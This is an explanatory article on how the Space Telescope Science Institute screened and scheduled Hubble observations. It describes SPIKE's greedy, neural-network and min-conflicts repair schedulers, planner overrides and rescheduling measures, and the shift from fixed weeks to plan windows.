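Reid says that some observations go through several rounds of changes before planners can schedule them, because of issues such as the volume of data they produce. STScI gives only conditional acceptance to programs that observe very brief events, such as eclipses in some close pairs of stars, because Hubble's position is hard to predict.

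### Protecting the ultraviolet detectors

Some observations that are easy to schedule could damage the telescope. Hubble's Cosmic Origins Spectrograph (COS), Space Telescope Imaging Spectrograph (STIS) and Advanced Camera for Surveys have detectors that count individual photons, mostly in ultraviolet light. Too much light can harm these detectors. COS has safety mechanisms that reduce the detector's voltage if it receives too much light, but damage can sometimes occur anyway, according to STScI's *10.1 Introduction*, which opens the handbook chapter on the subject. Lowering the voltage also disrupts the observing schedule. Astronomers and STScI staff therefore check the target and its surroundings for bright objects beforehand.

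The astronomer makes the first check, with two pieces of software. One is an exposure time calculator, which predicts how many photons per second the detector will count from a given source. The other is the Bright Object Tool in APT, which searches for other stars that might fall into the instrument's openings. For COS, it normally has to clear a circle 43 arcseconds across, because the telescope's roll angle affects which stars the instrument sees. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

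According to STScI's *10.4 Tools for Bright-Object Screening*, the tool looks up each star in the second version of the guide-star catalogue, which lists brightness in visible light. If the catalogue has only one brightness measurement for a star, the tool assumes that the star is of a very hot type that emits a great deal of ultraviolet, and clears it automatically if even a star of that type would be safe. The tool also uses a catalogue from the ultraviolet satellite GALEX, which can reveal hazards such as a cool star's undiscovered hot companion. It labels the GALEX sources as safe, unsafe or unknown, and someone must investigate any that are unsafe or unknown.

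The software leaves several things for people to check:

- GALEX did not observe the whole sky, so astronomers must make sure that it covered their field.
- A bright star 5 to 15 arcseconds from the centre of the main COS aperture can scatter light into it. The tool does not search for these stars, and STScI's *10.5 Policies and Procedures* tells astronomers to check for them by hand.
- On the ultraviolet detectors in STIS, two stars that are each within the limit can fall on the same small area and exceed it together, as STScI's *7.7 MAMA Bright Object Limits* points out.

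Astronomers include the calculator's reference numbers in their Phase II programs and report any star they could not clear. STScI then makes its own check. For COS, STScI will observe a target only if the contact scientist, an instrument specialist whom STScI assigns to the program, judges it reasonably certain that the target is safe. For STIS, STScI's *2.8 Prime and Parallel Observing* says that staff screen every exposure that uses the ultraviolet detectors before scheduling it.

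For COS, the screening limits are at least a factor of two below the level of actual risk, according to STScI's *10.6 On-Orbit Protection Procedures*. These limits are the first of five levels of protection for the instrument's far-ultraviolet detector. If an observation passes the screening but triggers the safety mechanisms in orbit, STScI will not repeat it, so astronomers have a reason to do their own checks carefully.

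The handbook describes this screening without mentioning SPIKE. For most targets, a nearby bright star is equally dangerous on every date, so it doesn't affect when to observe. But the screening can affect the long-range plan if a dangerous star would enter one of the instrument's openings only at certain roll angles. The astronomer can then ask for an orientation that keeps the star out, which makes the observation safe but leaves fewer dates for it. The astronomer must request this restriction in Phase I.

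Planners must assign scheduling windows for planets, comets and other moving targets before anyone can check the surrounding fields for bright objects, because the stars near a moving target depend on the date. If the windows later change, someone may have to check the fields again, according to STScI's *10.7 Bright Object Protection for Solar System Observations*. The Bright Object Tool can now do these checks automatically, with advice from the contact scientist.

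Stars that vary in brightness are harder to check, because a star that was safe when the astronomer submitted the program may not be safe when Hubble observes it. For stars that flare, STScI permits COS observations only if the contact scientist is convinced that even the brightest flare would be within the limits. For other targets that can change within days, STScI may postpone the decision until the last day. In that case, the astronomer must arrange to measure the target's brightness on at least seven consecutive nights before the observation, with the final measurement less than 24 hours ahead.

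Staff set up the visit with a small offset, so that Hubble will point at blank sky beside the target. If the contact scientist judges from the latest measurements that the observation is safe, staff send a command to remove the offset and Hubble observes the target. Otherwise Hubble observes the blank sky, and STScI charges the orbits to the program and does not reschedule the observation. In both cases, the visit takes place at its scheduled time.

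## How SPIKE searches for a schedule

After checking the programs one at a time, planners have to fit visits from all of them into the same weeks. Sponsler and Johnston note that such problems are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that will solve every large case in a reasonable time. SPIKE's developers therefore wanted a method that would usually find a good schedule quickly, even if it could not prove that the schedule was the best possible.

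SPIKE's developers gave it three kinds of automatic scheduler: quick "greedy" procedures, a neural network, and a repair method that replaced the network. They also built prototypes of others, including a genetic algorithm, which produces new schedules by combining parts of earlier ones. In *Genetic Algorithms Applied to the Scheduling of The Hubble Space Telescope*, Sponsler found that the genetic algorithm could evolve complete schedules but took longer than the neural network.

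### Measuring the quality of a schedule

Summed suitability is one measure that SPIKE can easily calculate. Miller and Johnston define it as the sum, over all visits, of each visit's highest suitability in any week still open to it. A visit that SPIKE has committed has only one open week, so it contributes its suitability in that week. A visit with no open weeks contributes nothing.

Consider an invented plan of three weeks, each with room for two visits. Six visits, A to F, have these suitabilities:

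| Visit | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| F | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Adding the highest value from each of the six rows gives 5.2, but no schedule can reach that total because week 1 is the best week for five visits and has room for only two. The best schedule puts A and B in week 1, D and F in week 2, and E in week 3, for a summed suitability of 4.2.

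Swapping C for A or B would give the same total, even if C belonged to a low-priority program and the others did not. Summed suitability does not reflect priority, and it counts a short visit as much as a long one. It also depends on the judgements behind the suitability values. Miller and Johnston therefore mention a second measure, the number of visits that become impossible to schedule during the search. Johnston adds a third, the total observing time on the schedule.

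### Greedy procedures

SPIKE's simplest schedulers assign one visit to a week, then work out how this affects the other visits. They repeat this until they can place no more visits. Computer scientists call these schedulers greedy because each step does what is best for one visit without considering the rest.

The procedures differ in how they choose the next visit. One picks the visit and week with the highest average suitability, and breaks ties by taking the first visit it examined. In the example, it would put D and E in week 1, where both have a suitability of 1. That would fill the week and leave nowhere for A, B or C. The procedure would then put F in week 2 and stop, with three visits scheduled and a summed suitability of 2.8. D and E could have gone in other weeks with little loss of suitability, but the procedure never goes back to move them.

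Another procedure starts with the visit that has the least available time. It would deal with A, B, C and F before the more flexible D and E, and would find the best schedule in this case. A third starts with the visit that has the most links to others, and breaks ties by available time.

Miller and Johnston say these procedures are fast, but it was already well known that they could produce very poor schedules, with many visits left out or placed at times of low suitability. Planners could reduce the risk by restricting a procedure to a "focus set" of visits. For example, they could run it on the high-priority visits first so that supplemental visits did not take their places.

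In Cycle 0, planners used the greedy procedures and did a good deal of scheduling by hand. SPIKE's later nightly planner, which assigns plan windows, also starts with a greedy choice for each new observation. According to Giuliano, however, it then uses a random search to adjust the load on resources.

### A grid of neurons

Johnston worked with Hans-Martin Adorf of the Space Telescope European Coordinating Facility, near Munich, on a more flexible scheduler. They called their design the Guarded Discrete Stochastic network. It is a neural network, a set of simple units called neurons that turn on or off depending on their combined inputs.

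The neurons form a grid with a row for each visit and a column for each week. A plan with 1,000 visits and 52 weeks would need 52,000 neurons. If the neuron in row D and column 2 is on, visit D is assigned to week 2.

Johnston and Adorf, in *Learning in Stochastic Neural Networks for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, give the total input to a neuron as:

x(i,j) = b(i,j) + Σ W(i,j; m,n) × y(m,n)

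Here x(i,j) is the input to the neuron for visit i in week j, and b(i,j) is that neuron's bias, a fixed amount. The sum covers the other neurons, where y(m,n) is 1 if a neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and W is the strength of the connection. A positive input tends to turn a neuron on, and a negative input tends to turn it off.

Many neural networks learn their connection strengths from examples. This one does not need to, because SPIKE can calculate them from the constraints. According to Miller and Johnston, each neuron's input has four parts:

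- The first represents the visit's own suitability in that week. SPIKE multiplies suitabilities but the network adds its inputs, so SPIKE uses the logarithm of the average suitability. A suitability of 1 adds nothing and lower values add a penalty. Zero has no logarithm, so SPIKE substitutes a negative number too large for any positive input to overcome.
- The second represents links with other visits. If committing visit A to week 2 makes week 6 less suitable for visit B, the first neuron reduces the input to the second.
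- The third represents resources. When a week no longer has enough room for an uncommitted visit, the visit's neuron for that week receives a large negative input.
- The fourth comes from a "guard" neuron attached to the row.

The network starts with a rough schedule or with every neuron off. The program picks a row at random and switches the neuron whose state conflicts most with its input, such as one that is on despite a large negative input. It then updates the row's guard and picks another row. Johnston and Adorf found this much more effective than picking single neurons at random from the whole grid.

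### What the guards do

Without guards, the design would be a Hopfield network, a standard type in which connections are symmetric, so any two neurons affect each other equally. This symmetry guarantees that the network will eventually settle into a stable state. But a stable state may leave many visits unscheduled, and Miller and Johnston point out that even an empty schedule can be stable.

The guards are meant to prevent this. When every neuron in a row is off, the row's guard turns on and sends them all a positive input. Once one neuron turns on, the guard sends the others a large negative input so that the visit is not scheduled in two different weeks.

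Suppose visit Q has two possible weeks, but either would break a timing link with a visit already on the schedule. In a Hopfield network, both of Q's neurons could stay off indefinitely. With a guard, one of them turns on anyway, and Q conflicts with a scheduled visit, P. If the program picks P's row next, it may turn off P's neuron for that week. P's guard then pushes P towards a different week, which may work for both visits.

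Because a guard's connections are not symmetric, however, the network may never settle. For example, P and Q might displace each other repeatedly. SPIKE therefore stops the network after a set number of changes and can restart it from the beginning. *Scheduling with neural networks* calls this a "Las Vegas-type" algorithm, one that uses chance in its search and may need several attempts. In practice, the network ran fast enough for SPIKE to produce and compare many trial schedules.

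Johnston and Adorf also tested the network on the n-queens puzzle, in which the solver places n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. With 1,024 queens, the network found a solution in less than 12 minutes on a TI Explorer II workstation. It switched neurons 1,196 times, close to the minimum of 1,024. Earlier methods based on systematic search had trouble with about 100 queens.

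The pair found that adding constraints implied by those already specified could improve the network. On three random puzzles with 30 variables, the network typically needed about 115 changes to reach a solution. After three short training runs, in which a separate program looked for implied constraints, it needed about 45. For Hubble, SPIKE derived the implied constraints between visits before the search began.

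### Why the network worked

Johnston joined Steven Minton and two other researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center to find out why the network performed so well. *Minimizing Conflicts* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1992) describes how they tested two explanations.

They first suspected that the network did well because of its randomness. A systematic search can spend a long time in a region that contains no solutions, while a random one moves elsewhere. They tried a purely random search on the queens puzzle, and it did better than a simple systematic search but much worse than the network.

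Their second explanation was that the network could use more information. A conventional search builds a schedule one item at a time and can use information only about the items already placed. The network can work with a complete or nearly complete schedule, even when parts of it conflict, so it can identify which visits are causing conflicts and where in the schedule they would cause fewer.

Minton and colleagues concluded that the network's success had little to do with its neurons. The network was, in effect, moving items to the places where they broke the fewest constraints, and an ordinary program could do the same by counting the broken constraints. They called this rule "min-conflicts".

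On representative test data for SPIKE, a program based on the rule was as effective as the network. It also ran about ten times faster and needed much less memory. Some of the speedup came from other changes, such as writing the new program in C instead of Lisp. By late 1991, Johnston was calling the network obsolete.

### Repairing a flawed schedule

The repair method begins with an initial guess, a schedule that gives every visit a week but may break constraints or overfill some weeks. It then moves visits to reduce the number of conflicts, and finally removes any visits that still do not fit.

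A conflict is a constraint that a visit violates in its present week or would violate in another. SPIKE keeps a count of conflicts for each visit in every week it could occupy. At each step, it moves the visit with the most conflicts to the week where it would have the fewest. In the account by Minton and colleagues, the counts include only hard constraints, which a schedule must not break. SPIKE uses preferences to choose between weeks with equal counts.

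Suppose the initial guess for the six visits in the earlier example puts F in week 2 and the other five in week 1. For simplicity, each visit has one conflict for every visit over the limit of two in its week.

| Stage | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Excess visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | A, B, C, D, E | F | none | 3 |
| D moves | A, B, C, E | D, F | none | 2 |
| E moves | A, B, C | D, F | E | 1 |
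| SPIKE removes C | A, B | D, F | E | 0 |

At first, each of the five visits in week 1 has three conflicts. If SPIKE selects A, B or C, it leaves the visit in week 1 because no other week is allowed. If it selects D, it moves D to week 2, where D would have no conflicts. The visits left in week 1 now have two conflicts each. When SPIKE selects E, it moves E to week 3.

A, B and C then have only two places between them, so no move can resolve the conflict. SPIKE keeps trying up to a preset limit on effort, without trying to prove that the conflict is unsolvable, and then starts removing visits. Johnston says it chooses visits with lower priority, more conflicts and lower suitability. If A and B belong to high-priority programs and C to a supplemental one, SPIKE removes C.

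Week 3 still has room for a visit, but C cannot go there. SPIKE makes a final pass through the unscheduled visits to fill such gaps, taking the best candidates first. If the pool contained a seventh visit that could go in week 3, SPIKE could add it in this pass.

Hubble needed the removal step because STScI deliberately oversubscribed the telescope, so planners knew before the search began that no schedule could hold every visit. Removal also let SPIKE stop at any time after the initial guess and still produce a workable schedule. If it had stopped before moving D and E, for example, it would have had to remove three visits from week 1 instead of one.

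Johnston calls the removal technique "rather simple" and says the developers had studied this last phase very little. They had put much more work into the initial guess and the repairs, although removal determined which astronomers' visits were dropped from the plan.

### Choosing the initial guess

Johnston's team tested more than a thousand combinations of rules for making the initial guess, running each several times on sample problems. The rule they adopted starts with the most constrained visits, which are those with the fewest weeks tied for the least conflict. It assigns each visit to whichever of its tied weeks has the highest suitability.

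This rule would have avoided the bad start in the example. It would have placed A, B, C and F first, because each has only one possible week. Week 1 would then have been overfull, so the rule would have put D in week 2 and E in week 3. The only remaining problem would have been the excess visit in week 1.

The queens puzzle shows how much a good start can help. With a million queens, Minton and colleagues' initial guess left an average of about 13 in conflict. Their program then solved the puzzle in about 50 moves, roughly the same number as for a hundred queens. When they started from random positions, the number of moves grew in proportion to the size of the board.

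They also explained the effect mathematically, using a simplified problem with only one solution. Suppose the program is about to repair a visit, and d visits are in the wrong week. In its correct week, the visit can conflict with at most those d visits. In a wrong week, it may also conflict with visits that are in their correct weeks. If the visit would have more than d conflicts in every wrong week, min-conflicts is certain to choose the correct one.

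The chance of a mistake has an upper limit:

P(mistake) ≤ (k − 1) × e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

Here k is the number of possible weeks, c is the number of other visits linked to this one, and p is the chance that a wrong week conflicts with any one of them. The formula applies when d is less than pc, the average number of conflicts in a wrong week. For example, with k = 3, c = 20 and p = 0.5, the limit is about 0.3 percent if two visits are in the wrong week and 40 percent if six are. A program that starts close to a solution is therefore less likely to move away from it.

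The formula does not predict SPIKE's error rate, because a Hubble plan usually has many acceptable solutions and most visits are not linked to most others.

### Where repair can fail

Min-conflicts makes whatever move looks best at the time, so it can reach a schedule that no single move would improve, even though a better one exists. Johnston's team also tried a version that could backtrack through its earlier repairs, but found that the simpler method made better use of computing time. They dealt with poor results by running the program many times and keeping the best schedule.

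The method fails more often on some problems. Minton and colleagues tried it on a puzzle in which the solver must give each point in a network one of three colours, so that no two connected points match. When the points had few connections, the program sometimes coloured two halves of the network in ways that were each consistent but didn't fit together. It then shifted the boundary between them back and forth without much progress. A well-known method that coloured one point at a time did better.

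The method is also poorly suited to problems where a few constraints matter much more than the rest. Minton and colleagues give the example of a student's four-year timetable whose only conflict is that the university does not offer one first-year course that year. If later courses depend on that one, the student may still have to rearrange most of the plan.

They judged that such critical constraints were rare in Hubble scheduling, partly because SPIKE included implied constraints in its counts. Suppose that five visits must take place in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a trial schedule puts A last. If SPIKE used only the constraints between neighbours, it would count one conflict, between A and B. With the implied constraints, it counts four, because A must also come before C, D and E. The larger count makes SPIKE more likely to select A for repair.

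SPIKE could also give some constraints more weight than others, so it would repair the most important violations first. But in late 1991 the developers were still giving every constraint the same weight.

### Test results

The network and the repair method greatly sped up scheduling at STScI. Miller and Johnston reported in 1991 that SPIKE could create a multi-year schedule of 1,000 visits and about 5,000 exposures in less than an hour on a TI Explorer. Minton and colleagues cite an estimate that Hubble's original scheduling system would need more than three weeks to schedule one week of observations. However, that system worked out a detailed timetable, while SPIKE only assigned visits to weeks.

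SPIKE's figure came from system tests on nearly all the observing programs then available, but planners had not yet used either scheduler for real observations. They intended to start with Cycle 1, but SPIKE had a slow start in service, so by late 1991 there was still little operational evidence of how well the search worked for Hubble. After four years of operations, Miller listed a scheduler of this type among SPIKE's tools for creating and updating the long-range plan.

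The clearest measure of schedule quality comes from another satellite, the Extreme Ultraviolet Explorer (EUVE). Johnston reports that SPIKE's repair method yielded 20 more days of observing time in a year than the best method that built the schedule incrementally (about 5 percent of the year). But EUVE's observations lasted two or three days each, and SPIKE could schedule a whole year of them without dividing it into weeks. Hubble's observations typically lasted 15 to 40 minutes, so its gain could have been quite different.

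For Hubble, staff typically made many runs and adopted the best schedule as a baseline. They could compare schedules by the number of visits, the total observing time and the summed suitability. If one schedule included more visits but another used more of the telescope's time, someone had to decide which was better.

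## How planners place, lock and override observations

SPIKE's developers intended planners to stay in charge of the schedule. In *Automated Observation Scheduling for the VLT*, which proposed using SPIKE's methods for Europe's planned Very Large Telescope, Johnston (1988) called automated scheduling "fundamentally a support tool" for the people responsible for the decisions. They had to be able to see every aspect of the problem, try out alternative pieces of a schedule, and override any choice the software made.

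### Placing visits by hand

The most direct control was to commit a visit by hand, which a planner did by displaying the visit's suitability over time and choosing a week. SPIKE then updated the suitability of any linked visits and the room left in that week, as it did after an automatic commitment. The planner did not have to choose the week with the highest suitability. For example, if a visit had a suitability of 1 in week 10 and 0.6 in week 14, the planner could choose week 14 to leave room in week 10 for a visit that could only be scheduled then.

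Planners could also combine manual and automatic scheduling, for example by placing a few awkward visits themselves and then running one of the greedy procedures on a focus set. According to Miller and Johnston, a planner could either list the visits in the focus set or give SPIKE a criterion for selecting them, such as high priority or tight constraints. When using the neural network, planners could set a minimum suitability. If they set it at 0.3, the network treated a week with a suitability of 0.2 as forbidden.

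Another part of SPIKE, called Constraint Cascading Over Planning Sessions, let planners divide the pool into groups of programs and schedule one group at a time. Sponsler and Johnston explain that loading every program at once could have put about 15,000 activities into memory. This would have been slow, and a crash could have destroyed a complete schedule. Instead, SPIKE saved the decisions for each group and passed a record of the resources already used to the next group.

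The order of the groups mattered because this information passed only one way. If high-priority programs used 60 of the 80 hours available in a week, SPIKE would offer the other 20 to the supplemental programs. If a planner later added a five-hour high-priority visit to that week, the supplemental schedule would still be based on 20 available hours, although only 15 remained. Planners therefore had to finish scheduling or rescheduling one group before starting on the next.

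Miller and Johnston considered the long-range plan complete when every high-priority visit had an assigned week and there were enough supplemental visits to meet the oversubscription target.

### The first schedules, in 1990 and 1991

Planners relied heavily on manual placement in Cycle 0. After the initial checks of the telescope's basic capabilities ended in November 1990, they had to fit the guaranteed-time observations around NASA's timeline for testing the instruments. They had used SPIKE to check that timeline.

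For the guaranteed-time observations, planners displayed one program at a time and chose dates of high suitability. The greedy procedures helped somewhat, but Miller and Johnston describe the scheduling as "mostly manual". The neural network and an early version of the repair method had so far run only in system tests. These fairly tested whether the software could handle the size of the problem, but could not show how well its schedules would work in practice.

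Miller and Johnston do not say how many scheduling problems SPIKE and Transformation exposed during this period, or whether any were in NASA's timeline.

Planners also had to fit some observations into the schedule at short notice. Johnston says that in the first 18 months STScI handled several targets of opportunity, which are short-lived or unpredictable events, in as little as a few days. For one of these, Hubble photographed a great storm on Saturn in December 1990, and the pictures were later made into a time-lapse film.

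Manual placement remained part of the work, and Miller still listed manual tools alongside the automated ones in 1994.

### Locking visits and tracing conflicts

A planner could lock a visit to a particular week, for instance because another telescope was due to observe the same star then. SPIKE then kept the visit in that week while searching for or repairing a schedule, until the planner unlocked it. Planners could lock single visits or whole sets.

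Each lock gives the search fewer choices. In the earlier example of six visits and three weeks, the best schedule placed five visits, with a summed suitability of 4.2. It put visit D in week 2, where its suitability was 0.9. If a planner locks D in week 1, where its suitability is 1, only one of A, B and C can join it. The best schedule then has four visits and a summed suitability of 3.5.

According to Johnston, planners most often had to reschedule because a particular visit had to go on the schedule and would displace others. SPIKE helped them do this through what Johnston calls conflict-cause analysis:

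1. The planner forces the visit onto the schedule, even though it conflicts with visits already there.
2. SPIKE displays the constraints that this violates and the other visits involved.
3. The planner decides which of those visits to remove, and takes them off the schedule individually or as a group.
4. SPIKE returns them to the pool of unscheduled visits.

Suppose visit N has to go in week 30 but must also start at least three weeks after visit M, which is in week 29. N also needs real-time contact with the telescope, and visits P and Q have already used the allowance for week 30. SPIKE would show that N violates its timing link with M and conflicts with P and Q over contact time.

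M has to move if N stays in week 30, but removing either P or Q might free enough contact time. If P could go in only one other week and Q in ten, the planner would probably remove Q. The planner could then lock N in place and run the repair method to look for new weeks for M and Q.

### What a planner could not override

Removing other visits resolves only the conflicts that those visits cause. If the Sun blocked N's target in week 30, the observation would be impossible that week even if the planner removed every other visit. Planners could override the software's choices but not the telescope's strict constraints, which, Johnston wrote in the 1988 paper, "cannot be violated under any circumstances".

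A link between visits could be just as restrictive. In the example, M must start in week 27 or earlier. If planners are already working on week 24 and the Sun blocks M's target until week 28, no week is left for M. The planner can drop M, give up N's place in week 30, or ask whether the astronomer would accept a shorter interval, which would mean changing the observing program.

Planners had more freedom with preferences and some of the resource limits. They could accept a week of low suitability if they had a good reason. Since STScI oversubscribed each week, adding a visit to a full week was not necessarily a mistake, but it made the SPSS operators more likely to have to leave something out.

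### Deciding which visit to reschedule first

Planners could use conflict-cause analysis to see which visits were causing a conflict, but not to work out how to repair the plan with the fewest changes. Sponsler and Johnston proposed two measures to help with the repair. Rescheduling priority ranks the visits that need a new week, such as those SPSS has rejected. Disruptivity measures how much the existing schedule would have to change to fit one of them in.

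SPIKE would calculate a visit's rescheduling priority by multiplying several factors:

- **Linked visits:** the share of the visit's dependency cluster that is already on the schedule. Linked visits usually belong to one experiment, so this favours experiments that are nearly complete.
- **Program:** the share of the whole observing program that is already on the schedule.
- **Status:** 1 for a high-priority program and 0 for a supplemental one.
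- **Rejections:** 1/N, where N is the number of times SPSS has rejected the visit. After three rejections the value is 0.
- **Feasibility:** 0 if the visit has no suitable week left, for example because the telescope has already carried out a linked visit.

The table applies these rules to three invented visits, all of which still have a possible week.

| | Visit R | Visit S | Visit T |
|---|---|---|---|
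| Share of linked visits scheduled | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Share of program scheduled | 8/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Status | 1 (high) | 1 (high) | 0 (supplemental) |
| Rejections | 1/2 (two) | 1 (one) | 1 (one) |
| Rescheduling priority | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

R's experiment is closer to completion, but S comes first because SPSS has already rejected R twice. T has a priority of 0 because it is supplemental. Sponsler and Johnston intended this, since STScI had not guaranteed supplemental programs any time. Putting rejected supplemental visits last would give a chance to other supplemental visits that SPIKE had not scheduled the first time.

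Multiplying the factors also has awkward effects. A high-priority visit falls to 0 after three rejections, even though STScI expected to carry out all such programs. A planner would presumably have had to handle it by hand. A visit with no links is the only member of its dependency cluster, so the first factor, taken literally, would always give it 0. Sponsler and Johnston provide no separate rule for this case. They acknowledge that the factor is "a subjective measure".

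### Measuring disruption

Sponsler and Johnston suggested that disruptivity could take account of how many visits moved, how much the schedule's overall suitability fell, and whether other visits lost the resources they needed. For their two rescheduling methods, they used a simpler calculation:

D = 1 if any visit becomes impossible to schedule; otherwise, D = the fraction of activities that moved.

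If three of 30 visits move, D is 0.1. SPIKE could convert this to a suitability of 1 − D, or 0.9. Planners would then see a graph of how disruptive each week would be, alongside graphs for the Sun and other constraints.

This measure gives the same value for a move of one week as for a move of six months. It is also 1 whether the change forces one visit off the schedule or ten.

Both methods first fix the part of the schedule that is too close to change, which Sponsler and Johnston suggested should be about the next month. Each method then rules out the visit's old week and loads the rest of the existing schedule into the neural network, which can still move any visit after the fixed period.

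In the stochastic method, the network runs once and finds a new week for the visit, moving others if necessary. In the exhaustive method, the program tries the visit in each possible week, running the network each time so the other visits can adjust. It then chooses the week with the lowest disruptivity. If two weeks tie, it chooses the earlier one.

Sponsler and Johnston compared prototypes of the two methods on a test problem with 30 visits, 60 weeks and dependency clusters of three visits. They ran each method 50 times:

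| | Stochastic | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|
| Mean disruptivity | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| Standard deviation | 0.318 | 0.141 |

The exhaustive method caused less disruption. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.197, so the difference was statistically significant but its size was very uncertain. The standard deviations were more than twice the means, which suggests that most trials caused little disruption and a few caused a great deal.

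Sponsler and Johnston concluded that the exhaustive method was only marginally better than the stochastic method and might not justify the much greater computing it required. With 60 weeks, it could need as many as 59 runs of the network, while the stochastic method needed one. Whether the improvement was marginal is debatable, because the stochastic method's average disruptivity was more than three times as high. The extra computing might have been worthwhile for a planner who had to explain new dates to several astronomers.

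Sponsler and Johnston had expected a larger difference between the stochastic method and the exhaustive search. They explained the result by saying that the best new week for a visit is usually close to its old one, and the stochastic method should find such a week if the constraints allow. If they don't, the stochastic method accepts any workable arrangement, however disruptive, and the exhaustive search should do better. They also warned that they had tested only one problem, and that the number of links or the position of the rejected visit might have biased the result.

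By late 1991, Johnston was calling this a "limited study" and saying much more work remained. Both rescheduling methods also depended on the neural network, which the developers had replaced by then.

### Choosing among finished schedules

Staff also controlled the schedule by choosing a baseline from the schedules that SPIKE produced in repeated runs. Johnston noted in 1988 that "optimal" could mean different things at different times. The aim might usually be to get the most observing done, but after a disruption it might be to recover the old schedule or find out what was wrong with an instrument.

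Two decades later, STScI experimented with using SPIKE to show people such trade-offs. Giuliano and Johnston (2008), in *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Scheduling the James Webb Space Telescope*, describe a system for Webb, an infrared telescope then due for launch in 2013. The system was meant to leave few gaps in the schedule, drop few observations that could not be made later, and limit the build-up of angular momentum. Sunlight pushes on Webb's tennis-court-sized sunshield, and the telescope's reaction wheels absorb the resulting momentum. When the wheels approach their limit, Webb has to fire its thrusters, which uses irreplaceable fuel.

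A scheduler can combine such aims into one score by giving each a weight. But whoever sets the weights then decides the trade-off before anyone has seen the schedules. A weighted score can also hide a reasonable compromise. Consider three invented schedules:

| Schedule | Hours of gaps | Observations dropped |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 2 |
| Z | 7 | 7 |

Neither X nor Y is better than Z on both measures, and some people might prefer Z because it avoids the worst result on either. But if the score is a weighted sum of the two measures, at least one of X and Y beats Z whatever the weights.

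Giuliano and Johnston therefore kept the measures separate. Their system looked for schedules that were Pareto optimal, meaning no other schedule could improve on one measure without doing worse on another. They joined SPIKE to an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The algorithm gave each observation a number between 0 and 1. SPIKE sorted the observations by these numbers, scheduled the first 22 days' worth, removed conflicts and filled gaps. It then returned the results to the algorithm, which used them to produce new sets of numbers.

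Another search adjusted the telescope's roll to reduce momentum build-up. In preliminary tests, even trying 100 random sets of roll angles for each schedule cut the build-up by 80 percent. The best approach found good schedules first and adjusted the roll afterwards. It examined only 2,800 candidates but produced 79 percent of the best trade-offs found by three approaches with similar running times. An approach that adjusted the roll for every trial schedule examined 160,000 candidates and produced 14 percent.

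These experiments used simulated observations, the same time for every turn between targets, and best-case figures for momentum. STScI had started designing Webb's operational scheduler in late 2007, and Giuliano and Johnston listed features they would need to add before the scheduler could use their methods.

People still had to choose one schedule from the set. *Visualization Tools for Multi-Objective Scheduling Algorithms* (Giuliano and Johnston, 2010) demonstrated software that let several groups choose together. Each group could mark the results it preferred. For example, engineers might set a range for momentum, while science staff set one for dropped observations. The screen showed which schedules were acceptable to both groups, to only one, or to neither. If the groups could not agree, an administrator could override their preferences and choose the schedule.

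## From fixed weeks to plan windows

A baseline schedule soon went out of date, however carefully staff chose it. SPIKE's developers had planned for some rescheduling, but astronomers changed their observing programs far more often than STScI had expected. By the end of 1994 STScI had begun to give each visit a range of dates instead of the single week in the original plan.

### How often programs changed

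STScI had expected about 10 percent of proposals to change. Johnston reported in late 1991 that the actual rate was closer to 100 percent, and called its effect on the planning systems the most significant lesson since launch.

The misshapen mirror caused some of the revisions, but nearly every instrument had also behaved unexpectedly in some way, and each surprise led to more. Miller points out that astronomers often need to adjust an observation after seeing the results of another. Repairing the optics in late 1993 therefore did not end the revisions, and Giuliano wrote in 1998 that astronomers still reworked most proposals after submitting them.

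The ground system made these changes laborious. Its designers had assumed that most proposals would stay the same after submission, which Miller calls "a very poor assumption". One program could contain hundreds of exposures, some already taken, some on a weekly calendar, and some only in the long-range plan.

According to Johnston, if the astronomer then changed the program, staff could take the whole program back to the start of the process, which might waste the work they had already done. Alternatively, they could create a new program for the changed parts, but they would have to keep track of which parts of the old one still applied. Johnston says the amount of change put great stress on both the software and the people who ran it.

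The revisions also left too few programs ready, which limited SPIKE to one true long-term schedule by late 1991. Johnston expected enough programs to be ready for full long-range planning by the spring of 1992.

Johnston advised the developers of future systems to expect change from the start, because lower operating costs would make up for the higher initial cost. STScI had to adapt a system already in use. By 1994 it was cutting the time between preparing a proposal and carrying it out by about half. It was also reorganizing its data so that staff could process a change to one visit or target without redoing the others.

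### Why single weeks did not work

When a visit dropped out of its week, it left a gap that staff had to fill. Suppose Hubble can carry out 80 hours of visits in week 20, and planners have committed all 80. An astronomer withdraws a six-hour visit to revise it, and the SPSS operators cannot fit in a different visit of four hours. Planners could fill the ten-hour gap by bringing forward visits from week 25. But that would leave a gap in week 25, and the astronomers whose visits had moved would have new dates even though nothing was wrong with their programs.

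Miller gives two reasons why visits dropped out. Weekly scheduling used more information than SPIKE did, so it exposed problems that were invisible in the long-range plan. More importantly, in Miller's view, most proposals changed after long-range planning had begun. A more detailed model in SPIKE would therefore have solved only the smaller part of the problem.

In 1991 Miller and Johnston expected SPSS to schedule nearly all the high-priority visits, leaving mostly supplemental ones for SPIKE to reschedule. But the planners who introduced plan windows wrote in *Observing with HST III* that large numbers of observations could not take place at their planned times, and they called the old method "unacceptably unstable".

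STScI first tried to solve the problem by committing more visits to each week, so that the SPSS operators would have replacements when some dropped out. Miller reports that keeping the weekly schedules full required an oversubscription of about 100 percent.

The figures of 20 and 30 percent in earlier papers describe different things:

- **30 percent:** In late 1991, Johnston used this figure for the amount by which the requested observing time exceeded the time available. Sponsler and Johnston had also used it in 1990 for the excess that SPIKE's weekly resource limits allowed.
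- **20 percent:** This was Miller and Johnston's target for a finished long-range plan, which planners would reach by adding supplemental visits.
- **100 percent:** Miller's figure, from 1994, is the excess that each week turned out to need in practice.

For a week with room for 80 hours of visits, the planners would have aimed to commit 96 hours, but in practice they needed to commit about 160.

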